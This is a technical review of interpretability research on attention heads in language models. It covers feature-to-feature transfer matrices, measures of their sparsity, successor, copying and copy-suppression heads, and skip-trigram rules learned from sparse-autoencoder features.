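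To find tests that need less computation, Olah and colleagues ranked the weights by size, by average effect, by average effect with more emphasis on strongly active destinations, and by how often the weight had any effect. The rankings looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they recovered than by how many real weights they found, because real weights differ greatly in importance. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all of this as preliminary.

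Their loss test removes one weight at a time, but weights can interact when many are removed at once. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) therefore kept only the top-ranked weights of their 128-feature model, set the rest to zero together, and measured the loss at different cut-offs. With the paper's own learned ranking, the pruned model reached a lower loss than the original, so some of the removed weights had been increasing the loss, at least in this toy model.

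### Three measures of transfer sparsity

Whether a head's map counts as sparse depends on the measure, and at least three are reasonable. Raw concentration is the share of entries that holds most of the squared weight. Usage-weighted concentration is the same share, computed after multiplying each weight by how often its two features are active together while the head attends from one to the other. The retained-effect measure is the share of connections that must stay for the model to keep working when the rest are set to zero.

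The copying head with 16,384 features shows how much they can differ. We assume that its stray weights follow a bell curve, that only one feature is active at a time, and that an output becomes active at half the normal signal.

| Measure | Share of connections |
|---|---|
| Raw: entries holding 90% of the squared weight | about 44% |
| Usage-weighted: the same, after weighting by joint activity | under 0.01% |
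| Retained effect: entries needed for the correct outputs | about 0.006% |

The intended connections account for only 0.4 per cent of the squared weight, so the raw measure makes the head look dense. The other two measures are barely affected by the stray weights, because those weights almost never push an output over its threshold.

A connection's usage can also differ from its effect. A usage-weighted measure will count a connection that is active all the time, even if another path cancels it. Such a measure can miss inhibition too. If a connection is so negative that it always keeps its destination feature off, the source and destination features are never active together, so the connection gets a weight of zero.

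The retained-effect measure comes closest to what researchers want to know, but its result depends on what counts as the head "working". Reproducing the head's output vector exactly requires keeping all the interference, which is part of that vector, while keeping the model's predictions good requires much less. Results from the two versions are not comparable, and papers don't always make clear which one they use.

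### A trained model with every weight written out

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) made all three kinds of measurement on a trained transformer with one layer, four heads of width 64, a residual stream of width 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus an error term that keeps the output exact, and wrote out every weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This expanded the model from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million. By the dimensions they give, about half of these are OV weights, which run from a source token or position through one head to an output token or a transcoder feature.

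They scored each weight on effectiveness, which is how much it changes the predictions, and on helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. For an OV weight w that leads to output token j, effectiveness is

½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the head's total attention to the source token, p_j is the model's probability for token j, and E is the average over text. A large weight scores low if the head rarely attends to that source, or if token j is never plausible when it does.

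Their clearest example of interference uses the direct path, which bypasses the heads. The largest weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", as if to complete a word. In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only do harm. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from the same token. The example involves only tokens, so a poor dictionary cannot be the cause of the interference.

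For the weights from "IN" to the outputs, the median size is about a third of the maximum, so raw size shows very little concentration, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Size isn't always misleading, since the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were on pieces of Chinese characters and were also among its helpful ones.

A head's OV table can mislead when read alone. One transcoder feature, active on line breaks in computer code, got its largest direct inputs from positions in the text rather than from tokens. Positions also affected it through the attention heads, and the two contributions almost exactly cancelled, with a slope of −0.993. Someone reading only the OV table would have wrongly concluded that the feature depends strongly on position.

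Turner and colleagues then pruned the expanded model, starting with the least effective weights.

| Weights kept | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

For comparison, the trained model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing uniformly would give 8.32. Pruning by effectiveness did far better than pruning by size, both overall and for the OV weights. Pruning to 1 per cent, roughly the size of the original model, badly damaged performance.

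A better ranking would probably not change this much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43 per cent of the weights would account for 90 per cent of the total benefit, and 13.6 per cent for 99 per cent. Even the smaller share is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that the model is still dense in this basis. They suspect that the units are the cause, because several transcoder features and probably all four heads have more than one function.

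This is the best direct evidence on the question, but it has limits for OV circuits. The percentages pool all kinds of weights, so the OV tables alone might be sparser or denser. The model has only one layer, so its heads read tokens and positions rather than learned features. In a deeper model, the map between good features could be sparser, or denser, since there would be interference at both its input and output.

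### Masking feature pairs

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a project from the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, produced a much sparser table for the other half of attention, the query-key circuit. The researchers trained one dictionary for queries and one for keys in each of three layers of GPT-2 small. Each dictionary had 2,400 features, with 14 to 20 active at a time. They trained the dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern instead of the query and key vectors.

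Multiplying the decoders together gives a score for every pair of features in every head, or about 69 million entries per layer. The researchers argue that the largest entries need not be the important ones, because the scores don't account for how strongly the features are usually active or whether the two ever occur together in the right order. A model might even save space by placing query and key features close together if they never co-occur. The researchers therefore gave each entry a mask, and trained the masks to preserve the attention pattern while a penalty pushed them towards zero.

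Training removed more than 99.9 per cent of the entries and left between 25,000 and 51,000. Most of this apparent sparsity comes from dead features, which never become active.

| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Live pairs × 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,000 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,000 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,510,000 |

By these counts, between 97.8 and 99.3 per cent of the entries involve a dead feature, and removing them has no effect. A footnote in the study gives the sparsity among live features as 80 to 90 per cent. This is still substantial and close to the 85 per cent that Turner and colleagues could remove with a penalty of 0.07 nats, although the two studies preserve different things. The researchers also think they trained their dictionaries suboptimally, so the number of dead features may not reflect the model.

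They expected the OV circuit to be much easier to decompose because it has neither a product of two inputs nor a softmax. In the comments, a reader proposed computing a transfer matrix, as in the previous section. The person who replied agreed that OV should be easier and expected the difficulty to lie in combining the two halves into one account of the layer. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* likewise found OV tables generally easier to interpret than QK tables.

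An OV table needs no training beyond the dictionaries, but it is harder to make sparse than a QK mask. The softmax turns low attention scores into weights near zero, so a QK mask can drop any feature pair that only changes one low score to another. An OV circuit has no such filter, so every stray weight from an active feature adds to the residual stream in proportion to its size, and only a later nonlinearity can remove its effect.

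Masking an OV table would also produce a matrix that the head cannot implement. Keeping only the diagonal of the copying table, for example, would leave a matrix of rank 16,384, which a 64-wide head cannot produce with any weights. Turner and colleagues make the same point about their own pruning, where removing one of the expanded weights does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters. A masked table can describe the transfers that help the model, but the head implements them together with the interference.

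## What feature maps do copying, successor and suppression heads implement?

Researchers can predict the transfer matrix for a few kinds of head because they already know what those heads do. Copying heads repeat an earlier token, successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", and suppression heads make a repeated token less likely. Each behavior implies a simple pattern of large entries in the matrix, and several groups have found such patterns in trained models. However, nearly all their measurements use tokens rather than learned features, and most concern a few heads chosen because they fit the pattern.

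### Three ideal matrices

In its July 2025 notes, Anthropic describes a copying head as a map from each feature X to a feature say(X). The notes also include a third kind, prev(X), which indicates that X was present at the previous token. Anthropic expects the directions for these three features to be linear transformations of each other in many cases. If a single matrix turned every X into its say(X), a head could copy many features by approximating that matrix, without learning a separate connection for each.

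In the transfer matrix from X to say(X), an ideal copying head has its positive entries on the diagonal. A successor head's positive entries should be one step off the diagonal, and a suppression head should have negative entries on the diagonal.

| Active at the source | Copying head adds | Successor head adds | Suppression head adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | say(Monday) | say(Tuesday) | −say(Monday) |
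| Tuesday | say(Tuesday) | say(Wednesday) | −say(Tuesday) |
| Wednesday | say(Wednesday) | say(Thursday) | −say(Wednesday) |

The positive-eigenvalue test for copying would miss the successor head. If a list has an end, as the alphabet does, all the eigenvalues of its successor matrix are zero. For the seven days of the week, which wrap around, only one of the seven eigenvalues is a positive real number. SVD would not help much, because with perpendicular features all three ideal matrices have the problem of equal singular values. Recognising these heads requires knowing what the rows and columns stand for.

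An induction head depends on two of these maps. Suppose a text contains "Anna lent" and "Anna" appears again later. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "lent" attends to "Anna" and turns the feature Anna into prev(Anna). At the second "Anna", the induction head's QK circuit gives a high score to any position where prev(Anna) is active, so the head attends to "lent". Its OV circuit then turns the feature lent into say(lent), and the model repeats the word.

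Both OV maps are diagonal here, one from X to prev(X) and the other from X to say(X). The QK circuit joins them by matching X in the query with prev(X) in the key. Anthropic suggests that the QK circuit may also use a longer match. When Y comes just before the query token, it would prefer a key that had Y two tokens back. A previous-token head could supply the feature this needs by copying prev(Y) forward like any other feature.

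An induction head therefore has an OV matrix like that of any other copying head and differs only in its QK circuit. Copying heads can also differ in what they copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy whole concepts, and reports that a few heads in each model it examined seem to do both.

Anthropic presents its matrices as expectations and does not compare them with measured ones.

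### Successor heads in trained models

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for the off-diagonal pattern in the weights of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models. They used a modified version of the expanded OV matrix,

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

in which the output of the model's first MLP replaces the raw token embeddings. The first MLP changes how the model represents a token, and later layers seem to rely on the new version. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, found that deleting the original embeddings from GPT-2 small's residual stream after the first MLP slightly improved the model's loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

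Gould and colleagues tested attention heads on eight lists, including the numbers up to 200, number words, days, months and letters. A head passes the test for "Monday" if it raises the logit of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day. They call it a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens across the lists. They found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 Large has none. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scores eight times as high as the next best head.

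They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the first MLP's representations of these tokens, which partly shows how the head maps features to one another. For each number, they found the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit often shared this feature, and the most common one for each digit applied to 58.5 per cent of the numbers ending in that digit, on average. Passing the "ends in 3" feature through the head raised the scores of numbers ending in 4. So for numbers, the head partly relies on ten last-digit features, each connected to the next digit, and does not need a separate connection for every number.

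The digit features also had some influence on other lists. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head favour "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, these edits worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. They mostly failed when it was smaller, because the head generally favours later items over earlier ones. The digit features do not reproduce that bias, and they could not steer days or letters at all, so they describe only part of the map.

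Head 12.0 also completes acronyms, which a score based only on ordered lists would not reveal. In 128 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, Gould and colleagues found the predictions where removing this head lowered the correct token's score more than removing any other head. Succession accounted for 43.4 per cent of these predictions, completing acronyms for 23.8 per cent, and choosing an item later in the sequence but not the next one for 18.9 per cent.

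### Errors in blocks

In September 2024, Anthropic repeated the search in an 18-layer model with a harder test. The researchers used lists of ordinal tokens that included Arabic and Roman numerals, number words, letters, days and months. For each head, they computed a matrix of scores from every token to every other, and counted how often the correct successor scored highest among the tokens from all the lists. The best head passed the test for about 80 per cent of tokens and the second best for about 60 per cent.

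The other large entries formed blocks. For "1", the best head scored the correct successor, "2", highest, but it also raised "two", "second" and "February", which are second in other lists, and "3" and "4", which come later in the same list. It almost always suppressed earlier items in the same list. When the second head was wrong, it still mapped numbers to other numbers, and days or months to other days or months.

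A simple model accounts for most of this pattern. Suppose the head adds one amount for the right position and another for the right list, without checking that they belong together. With invented amounts of 3 and 2, the token "1" would have these effects:

| Output | Right position | Right list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| "two" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "3" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "seven" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

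The correct token always comes first, and the runners-up are the ones Anthropic saw.

This arrangement also needs much less rank. For seven lists of twelve items that wrap around, as the months do, an exact successor matrix for the 84 tokens has rank 84, more than a head of width 64 can have. The additive version has rank 18 at most and still always gives the correct token the highest score, but each of its columns has 18 non-zero entries instead of one. The blocks may therefore result from fitting many lists into one head.

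Gould and colleagues tested part of this idea by learning one projection that extracts a token's position and another that extracts its list. Combining the position of one token with the list of another gave a vector that decoded to the intended token in every held-out case. But when given these combined vectors, the successor head produced the correct next token only 90 per cent of the time, and only 12.5 per cent when the positions came from Roman numerals, which were not in the training data. The head's output evidently depends on something besides position and list.

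### Components shared between heads

Anthropic also looked for patterns that recur across heads, using independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method for separating mixed signals into independent sources. The researchers took the same matrices of ordinal tokens, flattened each head's matrix into one row, and stacked the rows into a table. With 100 tokens, for example, each row would have 10,000 entries.

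ICA then approximates each head's row as a weighted sum of components shared by all the heads. It chooses the components so that the weights are as independent as possible and their distribution is far from a bell curve. Anthropic expected this to suit attention heads because only a few heads should contribute much to any one behaviour. Each component can be reshaped into a square matrix and read like a head's own matrix.

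One component represented succession, with some overlap between related lists, so "1" led to "2", "two" and "second". Another represented copying, so "Monday" led to "Monday" and "Mon". A few components represented categories. One of these turned any number word or numeral into a nearly even mixture of small numbers in several forms, and also had a negative part in which every Roman numeral suppressed all Roman numerals.

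The succession and category components fit the additive model well. The succession component largely keeps an item's position in its list but not which list it belongs to, while the category component keeps only the list. A head with large weights on both would produce blocks like those in the best successor heads.

The weights can be negative, so a copying head and a copy-suppressing head can share a component with opposite signs. Anthropic notes that dictionary learning with positive weights would separate them. Either way, the method describes what heads have in common on a chosen set of tokens, and another set could give different components. It does not divide a single head's OV circuit into the features it reads and writes. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

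### From weights to use

A head with a perfect successor matrix might still not contribute to counting, because it may never attend to numbers or its output may be too weak. To test this, Anthropic ran the model on full sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5" and replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time. The three heads with the highest succession scores, in layers 10, 11 and 13, ranked first, third and fifth by how much replacing their output lowered the correct answer's score, which is good agreement given how many heads the model has.

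The heads ranked second and fourth, in layers 3 and 5, had low succession scores. They may prepare information for later heads or MLPs, which a matrix of direct effects on the output would not show. A faster, approximate measure of each head's importance gave the same top head but otherwise agreed poorly with the other methods.

Other models may rely even more on heads with different roles. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested the successor task in three models with about 1 billion active parameters each. Xu chose five heads per model that attend strongly to the current item. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after replacing the heads' outputs with averages.

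| Model | Five chosen heads | Five random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −38 | −21 |
| OLMo 1B | −81 | −58 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −2 | −21 |

In OLMoE, replacing a group of previous-token heads cut accuracy by 58 points. Xu chose heads by where they attend and did not examine their OV matrices, so these results don't contradict the weight-based findings. But the results suggest that a clean successor map, where one exists, may be only a small part of how a model counts.

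### A head that suppresses copies

The most thorough study of a single head's map examines head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and argue that it explains most of what the head does on ordinary text.

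Based on the weights alone, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most for 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, and in the most suppressed 5 per cent (about 2,500 tokens) for 98.86 per cent. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, 78.24 per cent of the source tokens that received more than 10 per cent of the head's attention were among the ten most suppressed.

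The negative diagonal is slightly blurred. In 42 per cent of cases on real text, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the first. The most suppressed token was usually a close relative, such as "prison" when the source was "prisons", or the same word with different capitalisation. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a token and words related to it in meaning, so its matrix has small blocks around the diagonal.

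They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. On the OV side, they kept only the part of each source token's contribution that points against that token's unembedding vector. On the attention side, they kept only contributions from the 5 per cent of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the others with averages. They compared the resulting predictions with the original model's on a scale where 0 per cent is the result of replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average, and 100 per cent means the predictions are unchanged.

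| What they restricted | Effect of the head preserved |
|---|---|
| OV side only | 81.1% |
| Attention side only | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The OV result is impressive because the restriction keeps only one output direction for each source token. But the same restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, most of which are not suppression heads. Head 10.7's score is therefore better compared with theirs than with zero, and it was higher than all of them. The score also depends on the measure, and McDougall and colleagues could explain only 45 per cent of the head's effect when they used the absolute change in loss on each prediction.

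Suppression heads also occur in models other than GPT-2 small, but they seem to be weaker in larger models. In Llama-2 7B and 13B, McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copies on general text, with much smaller effects on the output. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies the head that most suppresses a repeated name in each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. These heads' average attention to the second mention of the name was 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53, respectively. These values do not establish that the heads' OV matrices have a negative diagonal for other tokens.

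### A wider survey

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) scored every head in six models on 20 relations, including copying, country to capital and year to following year, whereas the studies described so far each searched for one behaviour at a time. They used the expanded OV matrix to count how often the correct output was among the highest-scoring outputs for a source token. The correct output had to rank first for copying in the GPT-2 and Pythia models, and in the top ten for most other relations. They also scored suppressive versions of each relation by reversing the signs.

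Between 20 and 36 per cent of the heads they classified had at least one suppressive relation, so suppression is fairly common on this test. But the threshold was low. A head needed to pass on only 15 per cent of the word pairs for a relation, a figure they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. Gould and colleagues required more than 50 per cent for succession. The scores also varied widely, and many heads, rather than only a few, implemented a relation to some degree.

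To check that the scores matter, Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads for a relation and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads. In Pythia 12B, accuracy at predicting the following year fell from 0.92 to zero, but only to 0.87 when random heads were removed. Accuracy at copying names fell from 1.00 to 0.24, while accuracy at copying in general fell only to 0.68. Removing random heads had no effect on either copying task. The scores clearly identify important heads, but removing so many at once is weak evidence of how clean any one head's map is.

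Among the classified heads, the share that implemented relations from more than one category, such as translation and factual knowledge, ranged from 38 per cent in GPT-2 XL to 11 per cent in Llama-3.1 70B. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o looked for patterns without a list of relations and found one in 62 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. But its input for each head was only the 30 tokens that the head amplifies most, with five outputs for each token, which is 150 entries from a matrix with about 2.5 billion.

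### Regular maps can still be dense

All these weight-based scores measure whether the expected output ranks first or in the top ten. They don't measure how large the other entries are, so a completely dense matrix can score well.

Suppose each of 50,000 tokens has a random direction in 64 dimensions, and the head writes the negative of the source token's direction. Every diagonal entry is then −1. The off-diagonal entries are typically about 0.125 in size, and even the most negative would rarely be much below −0.5. Each token would suppress itself more than any other token, so this head would do better than head 10.7 on the ranking test, but practically none of its 2.5 billion entries would be zero. The rank limit discussed earlier requires off-diagonal entries of about this size in any head of width 64 that suppresses the whole vocabulary equally.

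The weight-based results show that some heads apply a regular rule to the tokens researchers tested, and the removal experiments show that models use several of those heads. Neither result is evidence that OV maps are sparse in general. The OV restriction on head 10.7 is the closest to a direct test of sparsity, because researchers discard most of what the head writes and test whether the predictions are preserved. Researchers have also found successor and induction units by training replacements for attention layers, which doesn't require choosing the heads or tokens first.

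## Can transfer between positions be written as skip-trigram rules over features?

Most of what heads write follows no pattern as obvious as copying or succession, so researchers have to search for the source features behind it. Friedman and colleagues automated this search in GPT-2 small. They describe each feature in a head's output with rules of the form

[key feature] … [query feature] → output feature

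which is a skip-trigram with learned features in place of tokens. The rules predict early-layer features fairly well and later ones less well. But the test was lenient, and some of what heads do doesn't fit this form at all.

### Value scores and attention scores

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder, with 2,048 features, on the output of every head before W_O restores the full width. Each output feature therefore has an encoder vector u of 64 numbers. For the residual stream that the head reads, they used an existing dictionary of 24,576 features per layer. The value score of a source feature k with decoder d_k is

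val(k) = u · W_V d_k

These scores make up one row of the head's transfer matrix. Leaving out biases and dictionary errors, the output feature's input at position t is

z_t = Σ_s A_ts Σ_k f_k(x_s) val(k)

So far this is direct feature attribution for a single head, with the attention weights A_ts taken as given. The next step is to write those weights in terms of features as well. The attention score of a query feature q and a key feature k is

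att(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

and, ignoring a constant scale,

A_ts = softmax over s of Σ_q Σ_k f_q(x_t) f_k(x_s) att(q, k)

A single pair of features can now explain an activation. Suppose k is active at an earlier position, q is active at the current one, and both val(k) and att(q, k) are positive. The attention score makes the head attend to the position where k is active, and the value score then raises the output feature u. This gives the rule [k] … [q] → u. An output feature can have many rules, and a match with any of them predicts that the feature is active.

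No score depends on q and u together, so errors like "keep in bay" can occur between features too.

In the first layer, the residual stream holds only token and position embeddings, so Friedman and colleagues can label an input feature with the tokens that activate it most. They don't label output features with tokens, even in this layer. In later layers, an input feature may need rules of its own, which leads to longer patterns such as [a] … [b] … [c] → d, and these ignore the MLPs. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured the share of features at each depth that correspond to a coherent group of input tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was very high in the first layers but negligible after the first third of the model. In the Gemma 2 models, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, it fell and then rose again. In the middle of a model,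 researchers would therefore still have to interpret most of the features in a rule from examples, the subjective step that Friedman and colleagues wanted to replace.

### Choosing among 604 million pairs

Each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs of key and query features. Friedman and colleagues take the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, then rank the resulting 10,000 pairs.

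Weight-based ranking multiplies the two scores and needs no text. Gradient-based ranking puts a multiplier m, initially 1, on a pair's attention score and measures how much a small change in m would change the output feature, averaged over some training text. For an active output feature, the derivative works out as

∂z_t/∂m = att(q, k) f_q(x_t) Σ_s A_ts f_k(x_s) (v_s − z_t)

where v_s = Σ_j f_j(x_s) val(j) is the input that the output feature would get if the head attended only to position s. A pair therefore ranks highly only if its features occur together in real text and if the key's position has a higher value than the head's current average.

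This method can undervalue the most decisive rules. If a match already gets nearly all the attention, v_s and z_t are almost equal, so the gradient is close to zero. For example, if one position has a value of 1 and all others have 0, the factor A_ts (v_s − z_t) is 0.25 when that position gets half the attention, but only about 0.01 when it gets 99 per cent.

The search is also limited because it chooses the 100 query features for each key based only on that key, so two output features with the same key start with the same list of queries. The gradient can reorder that list but can't add a query the search left out.

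### The "If … then" feature

One output feature of head 0 in layer 0 activates strongly at the end of texts such as "If that's his attitude, then" and "If a funeral home is not moving the body, then". The highest-scoring pairs include the following.

| Key | Value score | Query | Attention score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 | 0.0183 |
| If | 0.139 | Then | 0.089 | 0.0124 |
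| If | 0.139 | you | 0.088 | 0.0122 |
| Both | 0.108 | én (a word fragment) | 0.076 | 0.0082 |
| Both | 0.108 | Position 69 | 0.074 | 0.0080 |

The top pair, [If] … [then], fits all three published examples. The search found this sensible rule from the weights alone, without any information about English grammar, which is encouraging.

The other rows are less convincing. Once "If … you" is on the list, it counts as a full match, so the rules would predict that the feature is active at "you" in "If you want to take the risk". The last row involves a feature that seems to represent position 69, but the study's sequences have only 64 tokens, so this pair probably never matters.

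### How accurate are the rules?

To test the rules, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features per head from those active in a reasonable number of texts. For each feature, they took the texts with the highest activations as positive examples and an equal number of random texts where the feature was inactive as negative examples. (They report 100 of each in one place and 150 in another.) They used some of the examples to choose rules and the rest to test them.

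They measured recall, the share of active examples that the rules identify, and precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. If the rules never predicted an activation, they set precision to 1, which inflates the precision of short lists of rules that rarely match anything.

Friedman and colleagues plot their results for lists of about 10 to 1,000 rules but don't give exact figures. Accuracy generally improved with more rules. Gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules than weight-based ranking, but had lower precision. Features in later layers had lower F1 scores and needed more rules. The paper concludes that around 100 rules describe a majority of features well, but doesn't define "well". The axis of the F1 plot stops at 0.8, so no layer's average is close to a perfect score of 1.

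Half of the examples are positive, so a rule that always predicts "active" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. An F1 of 0.7 would therefore be only slightly better than this baseline.

The choice of positions makes the test easier still. The rules have to predict the feature's activation at the token where it is strongest in positive examples, and at a random token in negative examples. For the "If … then" feature, a rule that checks only whether the current token is "then" would probably score very well, because few random tokens are "then". That rule wouldn't use the earlier "If", which is the part that requires attention. Friedman and colleagues don't report how well the query features predict on their own, so their scores don't establish that the rules capture a transfer between positions.

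They point out that random negative texts seldom resemble the positive ones, so the test includes few near misses. Active positions are also much rarer in real text than in a balanced test. Suppose the rules catch 80 per cent of active positions and wrongly match 10 per cent of inactive ones. Their precision is 89 per cent on a balanced test, but about 7 per cent on ordinary text if the feature is active at one token in a hundred.

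### Absence rules

Another feature in the same head is active at the end of web addresses. Its main rule is [://] … [com]. It responds to "http://video.cnbc.com" but not to "http://twitter.com", a difference that follows from the published scores.

| Key | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

When "twitter" is present, the head attends to it more than to "://", so the head moves less of the content that activates the feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule and "twitter" a distractor.

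A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let both key features have an activation of 10, so that full attention to "://" would contribute 1.19 and full attention to "twitter" would contribute −0.07. Suppose that the total attention scores, before the softmax, are 3 for "://", 4 for "twitter" and 0 for each of eight other tokens, which contribute nothing. Without "twitter", the attention weight on "://" is

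e³ / (e³ + 8) = 20.1 / 28.1 = 0.72

With "twitter", the denominator grows by e⁴, or 54.6.

| Text | Attention to "://" | Attention to "twitter" | Input to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "twitter" | 0.72 | – | 0.85 |
| With "twitter" | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The input falls by about 0.61. Only 0.05 of this comes from the negative value of "twitter", and the rest comes from the attention that "://" loses. If the feature needs an input above 0.3, it switches off. Any reasonable pruning of the OV table would delete the entry for "twitter" because it is so close to zero, yet adding the word removes most of the transfer.

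Distractors seem to be common. Friedman and colleagues took the strongest key and query for each output feature and looked for another key with a higher attention score and a negative value score. They report that most features have one and that the share increases in later layers. For the first layer, they give the share as over a fourth in one place and over a third in another. But this criterion is easy to meet, because there are 24,576 features to choose from and any negative value score counts, even the −0.007 of "twitter".

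The evidence from real text is more informative. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples that match a rule also contain its distractor, and activations are lower on average in those examples. In the first layer, Friedman and colleagues also inserted the token that most strongly activates the distractor at the start of matching texts, and the output feature weakened as they added more copies. They don't mention a comparison with neutral words. Any extra token takes some attention in a softmax, so neutral words might have caused part of the drop too.

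### Counting rules

A list of rules joined by "or" also gives the same result for one match as for four. But attention weights add up over repeated tokens, so an output feature can depend on how often a token occurs. A feature of head 10 in layer 0 responds to the word "games", and these are its four strongest published examples.

| Text (shortened) | Times "games" appears | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
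| Someone describing reactions to girls who play video games | 4 | 0.79 |
| Memories of bugs in old PC and Nintendo games | 3 | 0.63 |
| "best Wear OS games (Android Wear games" | 2 | 0.58 |
| A team's poor record in close games | 2 | 0.51 |

The feature could count occurrences of "games" through the softmax, although four texts that differ in many other ways can't prove that it does. Suppose each "games" has an exponentiated score of 5 and the scores of all other tokens add up to 20. The total attention to "games" is then 5/25 = 0.20 for one occurrence, 10/30 = 0.33 for two, 15/35 = 0.43 for three and 20/40 = 0.50 for four. If the feature needs a total of 0.3 to activate, it becomes active at the second occurrence.

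This works only if the total for everything else stays roughly constant. Otherwise the head measures the proportion of the text that is "games" instead of the number of times it occurs. Friedman and colleagues cite theoretical constructions in which the marker at the start of the text receives most of the remaining attention and so provides a fixed reference.

The output can also depend on how many times each token appears. Suppose the names of English-speaking cities have positive values, "Montreal" has an equally large negative value, and all of them get equal attention scores. The sign of the output then depends on whether the English-speaking cities or "Montreal" appear more often. Friedman and colleagues give this case as an illustration and don't measure it. A complete set of rules would need numbers and comparisons as well as pairs of features.

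### Do the features that attract attention carry the content?

The search assumes that the same feature at the source position determines both whether the head attends there and what it moves. It first finds keys with high value scores and then looks for queries that attend to those keys. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail. For example, an output feature might indicate that the previous token was an adjective. The head would then attend based on position but move information from an adjective feature.

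Kamath and colleagues found similar cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model reads "Aunt Sally", previous-token heads turn "Aunt" into "the last token was Aunt". But their attention scores come mainly from a first-name feature at the destination and, at the source, a more general feature for titles before names, which also responds to "Mr.". Someone who started a search with "Aunt" would find what the heads move but could miss why they attend to it.

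The multiple-choice question is harder to write as a skip-trigram rule. To answer "B", the model has to move the letter B to the end of the text, and Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible tend to attend to positions where a "correct answer" feature is active. By weakening this feature on option B and adding it to another option, they could shift the heads' preference and change the model's answer. A rule such as `[B] … [answer needed] → say B` would be wrong whenever B is not the correct answer, so the rule needs two features at the source, one for the letter and one for being correct.

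*attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* lists the 31 largest query-key entries and the 31 largest OV entries for head 0 of layer 13. The query-key entries involve 28 key features and the OV entries involve 17 source features, with no feature in both groups. This comparison is rough because the lists cover only a tiny part of each table. The head also seems to attend mostly to the previous token, which makes such a separation likely. Trained replacements for attention, the subject of the next section, allow more direct measurements.

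### Is one feature per position enough?

With 20 features active at each position, 400 pairs contribute to the attention score. A rule matches if one particular pair has a positive score, even if the other 399 outweigh it. Friedman and colleagues suggest that "If" and "then" could have a positive score while the features for their positions have a negative one when the words are far apart. If those scores were 2 and −3, the total would be −1, but the rule would still match.

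Even the sign of the total means little by itself, since a position with a score of 1 gets little attention if all the other positions have a score of 5. A rule that requires att(q, k) to be above zero uses a threshold that the head does not have.

Kamath and colleagues found several pairs of query and key features acting at once when Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Query features for "Mary" interact with key features for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The cross terms between these two pairs are weak, so the pairs behave like separate rules whose scores add. Kamath and colleagues also found smaller contributions, including a general tendency to attend to names, and describe the two-pair account as a dramatic oversimplification.

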